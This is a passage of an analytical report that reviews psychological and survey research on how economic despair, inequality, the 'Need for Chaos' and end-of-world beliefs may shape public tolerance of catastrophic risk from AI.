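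In the model, people whose resources tend to recover anyway have to be much worse off before stealing is their best choice. Expecting that nothing will improve, which is part of economic despair, therefore makes a gamble such as stealing more attractive. In prospect theory, the same expectation could make a gamble less attractive by lowering the reference point.

*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports four experiments in which people played a game based on the model. They stole more when their points fell below the threshold. Three of the experiments included a version without a threshold, in which having few points had only a weak effect on stealing, so having lost points could not explain most of the stealing. But the evidence went against the prediction that people below the threshold would ignore the size of the punishment.

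That failed prediction matters for catastrophic risk because people who were desperate within the game still seem to have cared how bad the worst outcome was. The bird in winter loses nothing by gambling, since it would die anyway, but a tenant who cannot pay the rent will almost certainly be alive next year. The threshold could make this tenant willing to risk prison or debt, but not death.

### Inequality and the urge to catch up

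People may also feel short of money because others have more. The psychologist Keith Payne and his colleagues tested this with a betting game in three experiments involving 811 people. According to Pacific Standard's *The Trouble With Trying to Keep Up With the Kardashians*, the bets ranged from a 90 percent chance of winning 28 cents to a 5 percent chance of winning $5, both worth about 25 cents on average. Participants who heard that earlier winners had taken home far more than the losers said they needed more money and chose riskier bets. Payne's team attributed the effect to comparisons with people who had done better.

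The team also found more Google searches for terms such as "lottery" and "win money" in American states with greater income inequality. Pickard, Dohmen and van Landeghem (2023), in *Inequality and Risk Preference*, found in data from 76 countries that greater inequality went with a greater willingness to take risks. Neither comparison shows that inequality caused the difference, since unequal places differ from equal ones in many other ways.

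Two South Korean experiments in Tae-Young Pak's *Relative Deprivation* come closer to isolating the effect of feeling poorer than similar people. Pak recruited about 600 working adults for each experiment. He falsely told some of them that they had about $750 less to spend than similar people, and told the rest that they had slightly more. In one experiment, participants then chose between lotteries with real prizes of up to 1,900 won, less than $1.50. Men who believed they had less took more risks than other men, but women who believed this did not take more risks than other women.

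In the other experiment, Pak asked participants to imagine leaving a good job for one that had an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a third. This time, learning that they were behind had no clear effect. People may take more care when their whole livelihood is at stake, or the results may differ because the jobs were imaginary and the lotteries were real. The estimate for the jobs was also too imprecise to rule out an effect.

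### Why poverty often makes people cautious

In most studies in rich countries, however, people with less income or wealth take fewer risks in experimental gambles, according to *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025). *A Review of Consequences of Poverty on Economic Decision-Making* offers the explanation that a guaranteed sum of money relieves an immediate shortage of cash. In one set of experiments it covers, poor people with savings in a bank account were more willing to enter lotteries. Another study found no difference in poor people's risk-taking before and after payday, and suggested that long-term security may matter more than having cash in hand.

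Studies in poorer countries have produced conflicting results on whether poor people are more willing to take risks. In one study, the poorest Indian farmers were extremely willing to take risks. Among farmers in Madagascar, going short of food was the best predictor of accepting hypothetical gambles. Other studies found more caution among the poor, or no relationship between poverty and risk-taking.

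The desperation threshold could explain both patterns. People just above it should be careful because a loss would be ruinous, while those below it have a reason to gamble. De Courson and colleagues tested this by surveying 472 British and French adults monthly for up to a year. Each survey asked whether they would prefer an even chance of €800 to a sure sum, which rose from €100 to €700. The researchers classed participants as extreme risk-takers if they accepted the gamble more than four times, which meant turning down at least one sure sum larger than the gamble's average value of €400.

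Participants rated their chances of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. Of the 5 percent of answers showing the least security, extreme risk-takers gave 12 percent, compared with their 6 percent share of the whole sample. People who refused every gamble were also overrepresented, giving 24 percent of these answers but making up 17 percent of the sample. Hardship seems to have pushed people towards both extremes, though among the least secure answers caution was still twice as common as extreme risk-taking.

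The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Risk-taking fell as people felt less secure and then rose again among the least secure, but only about 4 percent of answers lay below the turning point. The pattern did not hold up when de Courson and colleagues measured hardship by comparing income with unavoidable bills, and a second statistical method did not clearly confirm it. In the same data, people whose finances worsened during the year tended to become more cautious. The gambles were also imaginary, and the worst possible outcome was winning nothing.

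### Relative loss, absolute want and ruin

Much of the apparent conflict may come from treating falling behind and being poor as the same thing. The people in Payne's experiments learned only that others had won more, and the most dissatisfied Germans were not necessarily poor. People at any income can feel an urge to catch up when they fall behind. Poor people can lose their homes after an ordinary loss, which is a good reason for caution unless they expect to lose them anyway. A person whose factory has closed may feel both pressures and buy lottery tickets while refusing to put their last savings into a business.

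The size of the stakes matters at least as much. The experiments that found more risk-taking mostly involved small sums, and nobody in them could lose everything. None of the studies involved a gamble with human survival. In a few experiments, researchers reminded people of death before asking them to take risks. One influential study found that the effect of such reminders depended on how poor people had been as children. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* (2017) describes three attempts to replicate that study with British participants, none of which found the same pattern.

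Prospect theory still suggests that someone in hardship might accept a catastrophic risk from AI, but only if they saw life without the technology as a sure loss and extinction as not much worse. By the formulas above, they would be more cautious than a risk-neutral person if they thought extinction was more than about four times as bad as that loss. Most of the elderly hospital patients in the study that Bostrom cites gave answers implying that death was at least twelve times as bad as their illness. At a ratio of twelve, someone would accept at most a 5 percent chance of death in exchange for a cure, while a risk-neutral person would accept 8 percent. People in hardship would have to value their lives far less than these patients did for losses alone to make them more willing than a risk-neutral person to risk extinction.

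## People who want disorder: the Need for Chaos studies

People who gamble to recover a loss accept the danger for the sake of the prize. A smaller number may want the damage itself, or what they think would follow, like the young man described earlier who hopes AI will bring down the banks and the government. Political scientists measure this wish with the Need for Chaos scale. Their studies concern rumours, protests and government budgets, and none reports how high scorers feel about AI, so they apply to AI catastrophe only by analogy.

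### Destruction as a way to rise

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define the Need for Chaos as a desire to destroy the established order and begin again. They start from the idea that people can gain status either through prestige, by being good at things others value, or through dominance, by getting their way through fear and intimidation. Dominance-seekers who already have high status often defend the existing order because it serves them.

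The theory is about people who seek dominance but feel shut out. A former foreman, used to being obeyed, might now stack shelves for a manager half his age. Climbing back would take him years, but a general collapse would pull down everyone above him at once. Petersen and colleagues suggest that a destructive attitude could serve such a person's interests. A reputation for being dangerous may deter rivals, and antisocial people tend to handle conflict better than others, so they might prosper in a society full of it. Because the theory requires both a desire for dominance and a feeling of exclusion, a gentle person who lost the same job or a domineering person who kept it would be much less likely to want chaos.

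To measure the attitude, researchers ask people how far they agree with seven statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is "I think society should be burned to the ground", and another is about sometimes feeling the urge to destroy beautiful things. They average the seven answers and usually convert the result to a score from 0 to 1. Someone who gives the neutral answer, 4, to all seven statements scores 0.5. The 2023 paper sets no cutoff for counting someone as a chaos-seeker.

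Only one of the seven statements describes a catastrophe of the size at issue here. Respondents say whether they fantasise about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Even this disaster would not be extinction, and people who agree with the statement may picture themselves in the small group.

### What the American surveys found

Petersen and colleagues surveyed 10,921 people in the United States in eight surveys between 2018 and 2022. In the first survey, of 1,004 adults, the average Need for Chaos score was 0.17, and most people scored near the bottom of the scale.

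Several of the surveys showed respondents real political rumours, such as claims that Barack Obama was running a shadow government and that a Republican tax law would stop Medicare from paying for cancer treatment. Among people who scored one standard deviation higher on the Need for Chaos, willingness to share the rumours was about 10 percentage points higher and belief in them about 7 points higher. Ordinary partisans favoured rumours about the other side, but high scorers were also willing to share rumours about their own party. High scorers were no more likely than others to say they chose a story because it was true, but somewhat more likely to say that it would amuse their friends or mobilise people against groups they disliked.

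One survey tested the theory's two factors together. People who said they would take large risks to gain status scored higher on the Need for Chaos, and so did lonely people and people who placed themselves low on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. The link between status-seeking and the Need for Chaos was stronger among people who were lonely or placed themselves low. It disappeared among people who were not lonely at all or who placed themselves at the top, as the theory predicts.

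In another survey, researchers asked 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans whether they felt that someone was taking away their deserved place in society. This worry about personal loss was the best of the four predictors compared, although its effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in the worry went with a rise of 0.05 in the Need for Chaos score, compared with 0.02 for feeling held back from a place one deserved. People who thought that their group was losing its place scored slightly lower, other things equal. This differs from Runciman's view that group deprivation is the kind that leads to protest, and suggests that wanting chaos is not simply a stronger form of wanting change.

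Black men had the highest average score, at 0.30, and white women the lowest, at 0.22. White men averaged 0.25, but their scores rose more steeply than other people's as most kinds of worry about status increased. The researchers interpret this steeper rise as the anger of people who believe they are entitled to a high position. Black respondents worried more about their status on every measure, which may explain their higher averages.

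### Four groups and several estimates

Press accounts put the share of people who want chaos at under 15 percent, about 15 percent or 20 percent. Most of the confusion goes back to *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, a study by Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues. They surveyed 12,250 people in late 2018 and early 2019, about 5,000 each in the United States and Britain and just over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, instead of choosing a cut-off. It produced four groups. The second column of the table gives the mean of the seven item averages they report for each group.

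| Group | Average answer (1–7) | "Burned to the ground" | "Destroying beautiful things" | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | 3.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

The High Chaos group agreed with every statement, including the one about enjoying natural disasters abroad. Rebuilders had a negative view of political and social institutions but did not want to destroy beautiful things. Together, the two groups account for 15 percent in the United States, the figure in the Science News interview with Arceneaux, and up to 19 percent in Australia. The study's conclusion rounds the total for the four countries to around 20 percent, and PsyPost (2022) quoted that passage. "Less than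 15%" comes from a 2025 article by Dannagal Young and Arceneaux, which does not give a cut-off. The High Chaos figures, which range from 3 to 10 percent, are the better measure of how many people like destruction for its own sake.

The 15 percent are not the highest-scoring 15 percent, because the Medium Chaos group has a higher average than the Rebuilders. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set the Medium Chaos group aside because many of its members seemed to be answering carelessly. The Rebuilders scored above the neutral midpoint on only two statements, both about institutions being beyond repair, so many of them may simply believe that politics has failed. On the statement about fantasizing about a disaster that kills most of humanity, they averaged 3.5, which is mild disagreement, though the Low Chaos group averaged 1.3.

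The difference between the two groups matters for economic despair because most Americans who die deaths of despair have no college degree. In the four-country study, American men without a degree were more likely than graduates to be Rebuilders, who want to start again, but not more likely to be in the High Chaos group, who enjoy destruction. The model's estimates for Rebuilders were 13 to 21 percent of men without a degree, depending on their generation, and 6 to 10 percent of graduates. For the High Chaos group, the estimates were 1 to 4 percent of men without a degree and 0 to 5 percent of graduates.

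Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found a similar division among 817 German speakers. Three of the scale's statements seemed to measure enjoyment of destruction, and the other four a wish for chaos in order to rebuild. But the two attitudes were strongly correlated (0.64), so many people who hold one also lean towards the other.

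More recently, the University of Delaware's Center for Political Communication surveyed 1,600 American adults in February and March 2025, using four of the statements. Young and Arceneaux report, in an article that Asia Times republished, that fewer than 20 percent agreed with any one of them. Scores were highest among people who were under 40, had less education or paid little attention to politics. High scorers had more trust in Donald Trump, Elon Musk and DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk was then advising, and less trust in journalists, the federal government and people in general. Musk also runs an AI company, but trusting him while he was cutting government jobs is not the same as accepting a risk from AI.

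### Taking risks for gains and avoiding them for losses

If high scorers want to see the system fall, they might choose the riskier option whenever they can. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mindset to gain?*, using two American surveys of 2,704 and 3,002 people. The first ran in May 2023, as Congress argued over the federal debt limit, and the second ran that autumn, during a dispute that threatened to shut down the government.

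Respondents chose between two hypothetical deals affecting 6 million jobs. Half of them read that Deal A would preserve 2 million jobs, while Deal B had a one-in-three chance of preserving all 6 million and a two-in-three chance of preserving none. The other half read that Deal A would lose 4 million jobs, while Deal B had a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing all 6 million. The two descriptions are equivalent. In both surveys, as prospect theory predicts, most people chose the safe deal when the outcomes were described as jobs preserved (67 percent) and the gamble when they were described as jobs lost (about 60 percent).

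People at the top of the Need for Chaos scale, by contrast, were less likely to gamble when they read about losses than when they read about gains, by 20 percentage points in the first survey and 19 in the second. Fitz and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have already lost out find the chance to win especially attractive, and that choosing between losses reminds them how much worse things could get. The surveys did not measure these thoughts directly.

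The result is evidence against the idea that high scorers are reckless about everything. It does not show whether they want destruction, because both deals would lose an average of 4 million jobs. A person who wanted as much unemployment as possible would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

The reversal is also less certain than it appears from the headline figure. It was statistically significant only for scores of about 0.9 and above, which require an average answer of at least 6.4 out of 7. The average member of the High Chaos group in the four-country study would score about 0.84, below that level. The wording made no clear difference for scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Few respondents scored high enough to show the reversal, and the statistical model fits one smooth trend to everybody, so its estimate for the top scores depends heavily on the many people with lower scores.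 The surveys give better evidence that the usual effect of wording fades as scores rise than that it reverses at the top. Fitz and colleagues had also registered their prediction about losses in advance, but not their prediction about gains.

If the pattern carried over to AI, high scorers might welcome a dangerous system that seemed to offer them a new start and become cautious when someone described what it could take away. But the worst outcome in the experiment was other people losing their jobs, and someone might think quite differently about a gamble with their own life.

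### Whether losing status explains the wish for chaos

Fitz and colleagues found that income did not predict the Need for Chaos in either survey. They measured felt status only in the second, using the ladder, and found no significant link there either. About a quarter of respondents in each survey strongly disagreed with all seven statements, giving them a score of exactly zero. Half the respondents scored 0.10 or less, equivalent to an average answer of no more than 1.6 out of 7.

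The large cluster at the bottom suggests that most people reject chaos whatever their circumstances, so hardship alone is a very poor guide to who wants disorder. The theory can still hold, because it predicts a strong reaction only from dominance-seekers who feel excluded. If they are a small part of every income group, the average link between income and wanting chaos could be close to zero.

Arceneaux and colleagues had already argued that chaos-seekers need not be deprived in absolute terms, citing earlier research in which the Need for Chaos was more common among people with middle incomes than among those with low incomes. Their argument addresses the finding about income but not the one about felt status.

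Other researchers have also found little connection between people's place on the ladder and their Need for Chaos. Szala (2025), in *Exploring the Need for Chaos*, compared 400 Americans with 472 Poles. Among the Americans, the correlation between felt status and the Need for Chaos was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of −0.10 between felt status and the seven-statement scale, so felt status would account for about 1 percent of the variation in scores.

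Defenders of the theory have two possible replies. First, the ladder measures people's current status, not whether they have lost status. The foreman who now stacks shelves might have dropped from the eighth rung to the fifth, but he would give the same answer as someone who has always been on the fifth and is content there. Second, the relationship may not run in one direction. In unpublished data that Arceneaux described to Science News, he and the political scientist Rory Truex surveyed Americans throughout the 2024 election campaign and found higher Need for Chaos scores among people who felt either low or high in status. Arceneaux thinks the high-status group is afraid of losing its advantages. If people at both ends of the ladder score higher than those in the middle, a study that tests for a steady rise or fall could easily find nothing.

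The second reply makes the theory harder to refute. If low status, falling status and the fear of falling from a high position can all produce a wish for chaos, almost any pattern of results would fit. People who say yes to the question about losing their "deserved place" are also reporting more than a loss. They are expressing resentment and a belief that they are entitled to more, and these may be what the Need for Chaos scale picks up. A better test would be to follow people through redundancy or a drop in rank and see whether their scores rise afterwards. As PsyPost notes, the data in the four-country study are observational and cannot establish causation.

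Loneliness and ambition have predicted the Need for Chaos more consistently than income or rank. In Szala's American sample, the Need for Chaos correlated at 0.22 with willingness to take risks for status and at 0.14 with loneliness. Party and ideology made no consistent difference in either the United States or Poland. Poles scored higher than Americans across the political spectrum, and Szala suggests that Poland's history of upheaval and larger number of parties may explain the gap. Two samples of online volunteers cannot establish that explanation, but the comparison suggests that scores may depend on the country as well as the person.

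The evidence therefore supports a link between wanting chaos and feeling cheated or alone, but gives much less support to the idea that economic despair makes people want chaos. The theory might fit a wealthy man who thinks he deserves more admiration as well as a laid-off worker who feels that nobody needs him.

### Careless answers and stated wishes

Surveys are especially unreliable for measuring opinions that few people hold. Suppose that 1 percent of the public really want society to burn, and that another 4 percent click "agree" all the way down the page to finish quickly. The survey will count 5 percent as wanting this, and four-fifths of them will be false cases. The same carelessness would barely affect an estimate of a common opinion, such as liking coffee. In 2022, the political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues argued that inattentive respondents and vague questions had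 greatly inflated estimates of support for political violence.

A careless person who answers the Need for Chaos scale at random will usually average about 4, which puts them in or near the Medium Chaos group. In the United States and Britain, members of that group were more likely to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. A careless person who agrees with every statement would land in the High Chaos group.

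There are signs that some people are in the High Chaos group because they tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Arceneaux and colleagues also asked Americans and Britons about six political statements, on subjects such as immigration, the death penalty and the free market. In both countries, the High Chaos group agreed more than the Low Chaos group with all six, after allowing for differences in background, personality and ideology, though many of the gaps were not statistically significant. Americans in the High Chaos group were significantly more likely both to want an end to immigration and to say that the death penalty is never justified. Some people do hold both views, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result.

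Petersen and colleagues took several precautions. They added two statements in favour of order to one version of the scale, so that a person who agreed with everything would no longer get the top score. The distribution of scores hardly changed. They also repeated their analyses without the highest-scoring 5 percent of respondents. In one survey they removed people who admitted giving joke answers and people who had rated four very different politicians identically. High scorers in that survey were still more willing to share rumours, but only by 4 percentage points, the smallest difference in any of the surveys. The largest was 19 points. The surveys differed in other ways too, so stricter screening may not fully explain the smaller difference.

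Szala's screening was even stricter, removing people who answered too fast, failed attention checks or gave patterned responses. If 5 percent of Americans belonged to the High Chaos group, about 20 of the remaining 400 respondents should have scored near 6 out of 7, but the highest score was 3.44. Among the 817 German speakers, at least 25 should have scored near 6 even at the British rate of 3 percent, but nobody scored above 5.29. Both studies recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Szala accepted only those with a good record. Angry or alienated people may be less likely to sign up, and the screening may have removed some sincere extremists. Still, the true share of people who want destruction for its own sake is probably smaller than 5 percent.

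Careless answering cannot explain all of the findings. When Bertrams and Krispenz gave people the scale again one to five weeks later, the two sets of scores were correlated at 0.76. Random clicking would not produce that correlation, although a lasting habit of agreeing might. Carelessness is also unlikely to have caused the reversal that Fitz and colleagues reported, because people who chose between the deals at random would be equally likely to gamble under either description.

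Sincere answers may still be a poor guide to behaviour. High scorers in the German study were much more inclined to justify political violence, with a correlation of 0.48. In the four-country study, the High Chaos group rated their likelihood of joining an illegal protest higher than the Low Chaos group did, by 2.8 points in the United States and 0.9 in Britain on a scale from 0 to 10. These answers are about what people approve of or might do. The 2023 paper's only evidence of actual behaviour comes from a game played for money, in which high scorers more often chose the aggressive strategy but faced no risk of prison or death.

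### A minority that votes and a person who acts alone

According to the theory, most chaos-seekers want disorder because they hope to gain status from it. This gives them a reason to oppose human extinction, since they could not gain status if everyone died. In the terms used earlier, their loss *L* may be negative if a government collapses but strongly positive if everyone dies. They might still support a dangerous AI system, but only if they expected it to cause collapse without extinction, so evidence that AI could kill everyone might change their minds. The exceptions would be people who enjoy destruction for its own sake and do not care whether they survive it.

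A group this small has limited influence in a vote. Suppose 5 percent of voters want chaos and all of them vote against slowing AI down. If 60 percent of the other voters want to slow it, the measure still passes with 57 percent. The group could tip a close vote or spread rumours that sway other people, but many of its members may not vote. In Britain, Rebuilders and the High Chaos group both rated their chance of voting in a parliamentary election, out of 10, about 1.8 points lower than the Low Chaos group did. American Rebuilders were also less likely to expect to vote, but the American High Chaos group showed no clear difference.

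The calculation changes if one person can cause a catastrophe without anyone else's agreement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear explosion from ordinary materials such as glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use this method, but he argues that any large population includes a few people who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives need not involve status or poverty.

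Suppose one person in a million belongs to this residual group, and a technology lets anyone who has it destroy the world. The chance that at least one person would use it is about 1 percent if 10,000 randomly chosen people have access, and 63 percent if a million do. An AI system that could guide an ordinary user through making a weapon capable of mass killing would raise this problem, and winning the support of 99 percent of the public would not solve it. Developers and governments would have to limit who could get that kind of help, or build defences against the weapon.

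The Need for Chaos scale cannot measure the residual. High scorers have agreed with some violent statements, which is very different from being willing to die in order to kill everyone, and careless answers would far outnumber those from a group of one in a million. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey of 12,250 people that found no such person could rule out only a share above about one in 4,000, or around 2 million people worldwide.

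## Belief that the world is ending and tolerance of global risks

In the main study of beliefs about the end of the world, people who thought the end was near took global risks more seriously than others did and were more willing to act against them. Such a belief might still lead some people to put up with a dangerous technology. A laid-off miner who expects the Second Coming within ten years may see no reason to pay for AI safety, and a student who is sure that climate change will destroy civilisation first may see none either. Unlike chaos-seekers, they need not want any damage or hope to gain from it.

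### Five beliefs about the end

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 American Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data for the main survey.

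Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that previous studies had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. The new scale uses 25 items to measure five separate beliefs. The last column of the table gives the main results.

| Belief | What a high scorer thinks | How high scorers responded to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The end will come soon | Saw more severe risks, gave more support to extreme action |
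| Human cause | People will bring it about | Saw more severe risks, gave more support to extreme action |
| Divine cause | God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Gave less support to extreme action |
| Personal control | My own actions can affect it | Tolerated more risk, gave more support to extreme action |
| Positive view | The end will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk, gave more support to extreme action |

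*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9 percent of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Matthew Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Some of the respondents who agreed may therefore expect to survive.

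Evangelicals believed more strongly than other Christians that the end is near, that it will have a divine cause and that it will be good. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs. Nonreligious people scored lowest on nearness and divine cause, but were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause a global catastrophe. A person can believe in both a human and a divine cause, since a believer may think God will work through a war that people start.

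### How the beliefs relate to risk

Billet's team randomly assigned each respondent to one of five kinds of global risk: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (such as natural disasters), geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal (such as a pandemic) or technological (including unregulated AI and disinformation). Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate despite the possible harm. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions to address it: devoting 10 percent of American GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

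Unlike most polls on AI, the survey measured risk perception and risk tolerance in the same people. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in perceived severity and 16 percent of the variation in tolerance. They predicted people's responses to risk better than income or political affiliation did. But knowing a person's answers on the whole scale would reduce the typical error in guessing their tolerance by only about 8 percent. The figures cover all five beliefs together, so they don't show how much difference any one of them makes.

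People who believed the end was close tended to support more action that required sacrifice, which is evidence against the idea that people who expect the end stop caring. If most of them reasoned like the miner, they would rate the dangers as severe but see no point in such action. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, Billet says that these believers care deeply about the future. Some may still be fatalists, because an average can hide a minority who have given up.

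The survey cannot show that the beliefs cause the responses. For example, an anxious person might both expect the world to end and rate every danger as severe. The links remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, but some other trait could still explain them.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the UC Irvine release and the news accounts report results only for the five kinds of risk combined, not for technology alone. Only about 280 people would have answered about technology, or fewer than 50 per religious group if the groups were equal in size. Some of them may have been thinking about disinformation, which few people expect to cause deaths. The study is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe than the research on gambling or political rumours, but it does not measure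 how much risk of extinction from AI people would accept.

### Welcoming the end and supporting extreme action

People who think the end of the world will be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against those risks. Billet and colleagues describe this result as a puzzle. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain it, and neither did.

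One possible explanation is that the extreme actions appeal to these people for their own sake. Overthrowing the social order would end the world as it is, so someone who hopes for a better world afterwards might support it regardless of the danger. By contrast, spending 10 percent of GDP is not far above the average recommended share for reducing AI risk in Jones's simulations. This explanation would fail if people with a positive view of the end supported the spending just as strongly. If they mainly supported the overthrow, they would resemble the Rebuilders in the Need for Chaos research.

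"Tolerance" may also partly measure how well people cope. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. If so, someone with a high tolerance score could stay calm about a danger and still want to prevent it.

The pattern could also arise because some respondents tend to agree with survey statements, which may have inflated the High Chaos group. The three explanations have different implications for AI policy. People who cope well might support strict limits on dangerous systems, while people who want to overthrow the social order might support those limits only if they helped to overthrow it.

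### Fatalism and hope for renewal

Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome. The rule introduced earlier, that a person opposes slowing AI when *B* > *p* × *L*, assumes that slowing it would remove the danger. If slowing AI removes only a fraction *e* of the danger, the person opposes it when

*B* > *e* × *p* × *L*.

For a complete fatalist, *e* is zero. Such a person could put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent and dread it, but still see no reason to give up even a small benefit to slow AI down.

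Someone who hopes for renewal may believe that safety measures work but consider the loss *L* small because they expect something better to follow. Proof that the measures work might persuade the fatalist but not this person. They would be more likely to respond to evidence that an AI catastrophe could leave nobody alive to enjoy the new world, unless they trusted God to provide one anyway.

Hope for renewal can also motivate people to protect the world. The theologian Malcolm (2018) writes that Christians have always expected the world as we know it to end but also testified to renewal, and she treats this as a call to renew the earth. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026) describes research on mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than outright destruction. The paper concludes that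 evidence is mixed on how such beliefs affect climate attitudes.

Belief in a divine cause could reduce support for AI policy in two ways. A person might think only God can end the world, and so put the chance of an AI apocalypse close to zero. Or they might accept that AI could be God's instrument but think no law could change God's plan, which would make *e* zero. Billet's result for divine cause fits either explanation.

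### End-times belief and climate policy

There is more research on end-times belief and climate change. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) found that believers in Christian end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies to curb global warming. Barker and Bearce argue that people with shorter time horizons often resist making sacrifices now for benefits that may come much later.

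Suppose a climate policy costs a household $100 a year and will prevent $1,000 of damage a year, starting in 40 years. Someone certain that the world will end in 20 years would expect to pay $2,000 and get no benefit.

The same reasoning has a different result when the danger is close. A 40-year-old might normally expect to live another 40 years but be certain that the world will end in 20. This person would still lose 19 years of life in an AI catastrophe next year. That is about half of what someone the same age without the belief would lose, so the believer's *L* is smaller but far from zero. Short time horizons should therefore weaken support for climate policy more than support for measures against an AI system that might be dangerous within a few years.

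Billet's results suggest another explanation for Barker and Bearce's finding. Christian end-times theology usually combines the belief that the end is near with the belief that God controls it. When Billet's team measured these beliefs separately, believing the end is near was associated with more support for extreme action, while believing God controls it was associated with less. Resistance to climate policy may therefore have more to do with the belief in God's control than with the belief that the end is near. However, the two studies asked about different policies, so comparing them doesn't directly test this explanation.

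End-times belief also overlaps with politics. Pew Research Center's *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment* found that people who believe humanity is living in the end times were somewhat less likely to see climate change as a serious problem. This finding concerns how people perceive risk rather than how much they tolerate. The Washington Times (2022) quotes Pew's conclusion that party, rather than religion, is the main influence on Americans' climate opinions. Highly religious Americans lean Republican, and Republicans are less likely to consider climate change serious. Since AI has not divided the parties in the same way, findings about climate may be a poor guide to believers' views on AI.

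### Belief in an immortal soul

Extinction might seem less terrible to people who expect to live on after death. In *It’s the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) conducted five studies in which participants read an article predicting the end of humanity. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who did not. The second study, with 81 participants, also included an unrelated scientific article, which both groups accepted about equally. This suggests that believers were not just more trusting of scientific articles in general.

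The other three studies looked at symbolic immortality, the idea of living on through one's work, reputation or effect on a community. The researchers gave some participants a questionnaire to make them think about it (Levesque, 2016, *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting*). In the third study, with 80 participants, soul believers who had answered the questionnaire agreed less with the article than those who had not. In the fourth, with 144 participants, soul believers who had answered it agreed less than those who had thought about their own death or about severe dental pain.

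The fifth study moved the disaster 50 to 200 years into the future so that participants would not imagine their families dying. Thinking about symbolic immortality still made soul believers more resistant. This suggests that extinction threatens people's hope of leaving something behind, as well as their own lives and their children's. A retired teacher with no children and little money might still care a great deal about whether anyone will be left to remember her or benefit from her work.

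Participants in the first two studies judged whether an article was convincing, so the studies are mainly about risk perception and are weak evidence that religious people are more willing to accept extinction. A person who can read such an article calmly might be more willing to act on the danger, because they don't need to deny it. The samples were also small, and thinking about symbolic immortality for a few minutes may not have the same effect as years of unemployment.

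Researchers still know little about whether people are indifferent to extinction itself. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project based on the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. Researchers will ask people how they perceive extinction risks, what policies they want, and how they weigh action on these risks against other needs, including basic ones. Answers about these trade-offs could help show whether poor people give extinction a low priority because they don't mind it or because they have more urgent things to pay for.

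### Does hardship make people expect the end?

These beliefs could link economic despair to tolerance of AI risk only if hardship encouraged them. Felton quotes the finding that socioeconomic status explained less than 6 percent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. That figure does not show whether poorer or richer people held the beliefs more strongly.

Even if poorer people did, the effect on tolerance would probably be small. Six percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, and the 16 percent for tolerance to a correlation of 0.40. If hardship affected tolerance only by strengthening a single belief, and both links were that strong, hardship and tolerance would have a correlation of about 0.10, and hardship would explain about 1 percent of the differences in tolerance. Hardship could also reduce tolerance by making people feel that the end is near, which was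 associated with more support for action.

Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Young people have more years left in which the world could end, so they could be more likely to expect it in their lifetime even if trouble finding secure work or buying a home has not made them more pessimistic. If the chance of the world ending were a constant 0.5 percent a year, someone with 60 years left would have a 26 percent chance of seeing it, compared with 7 percent for someone with 15 years left.

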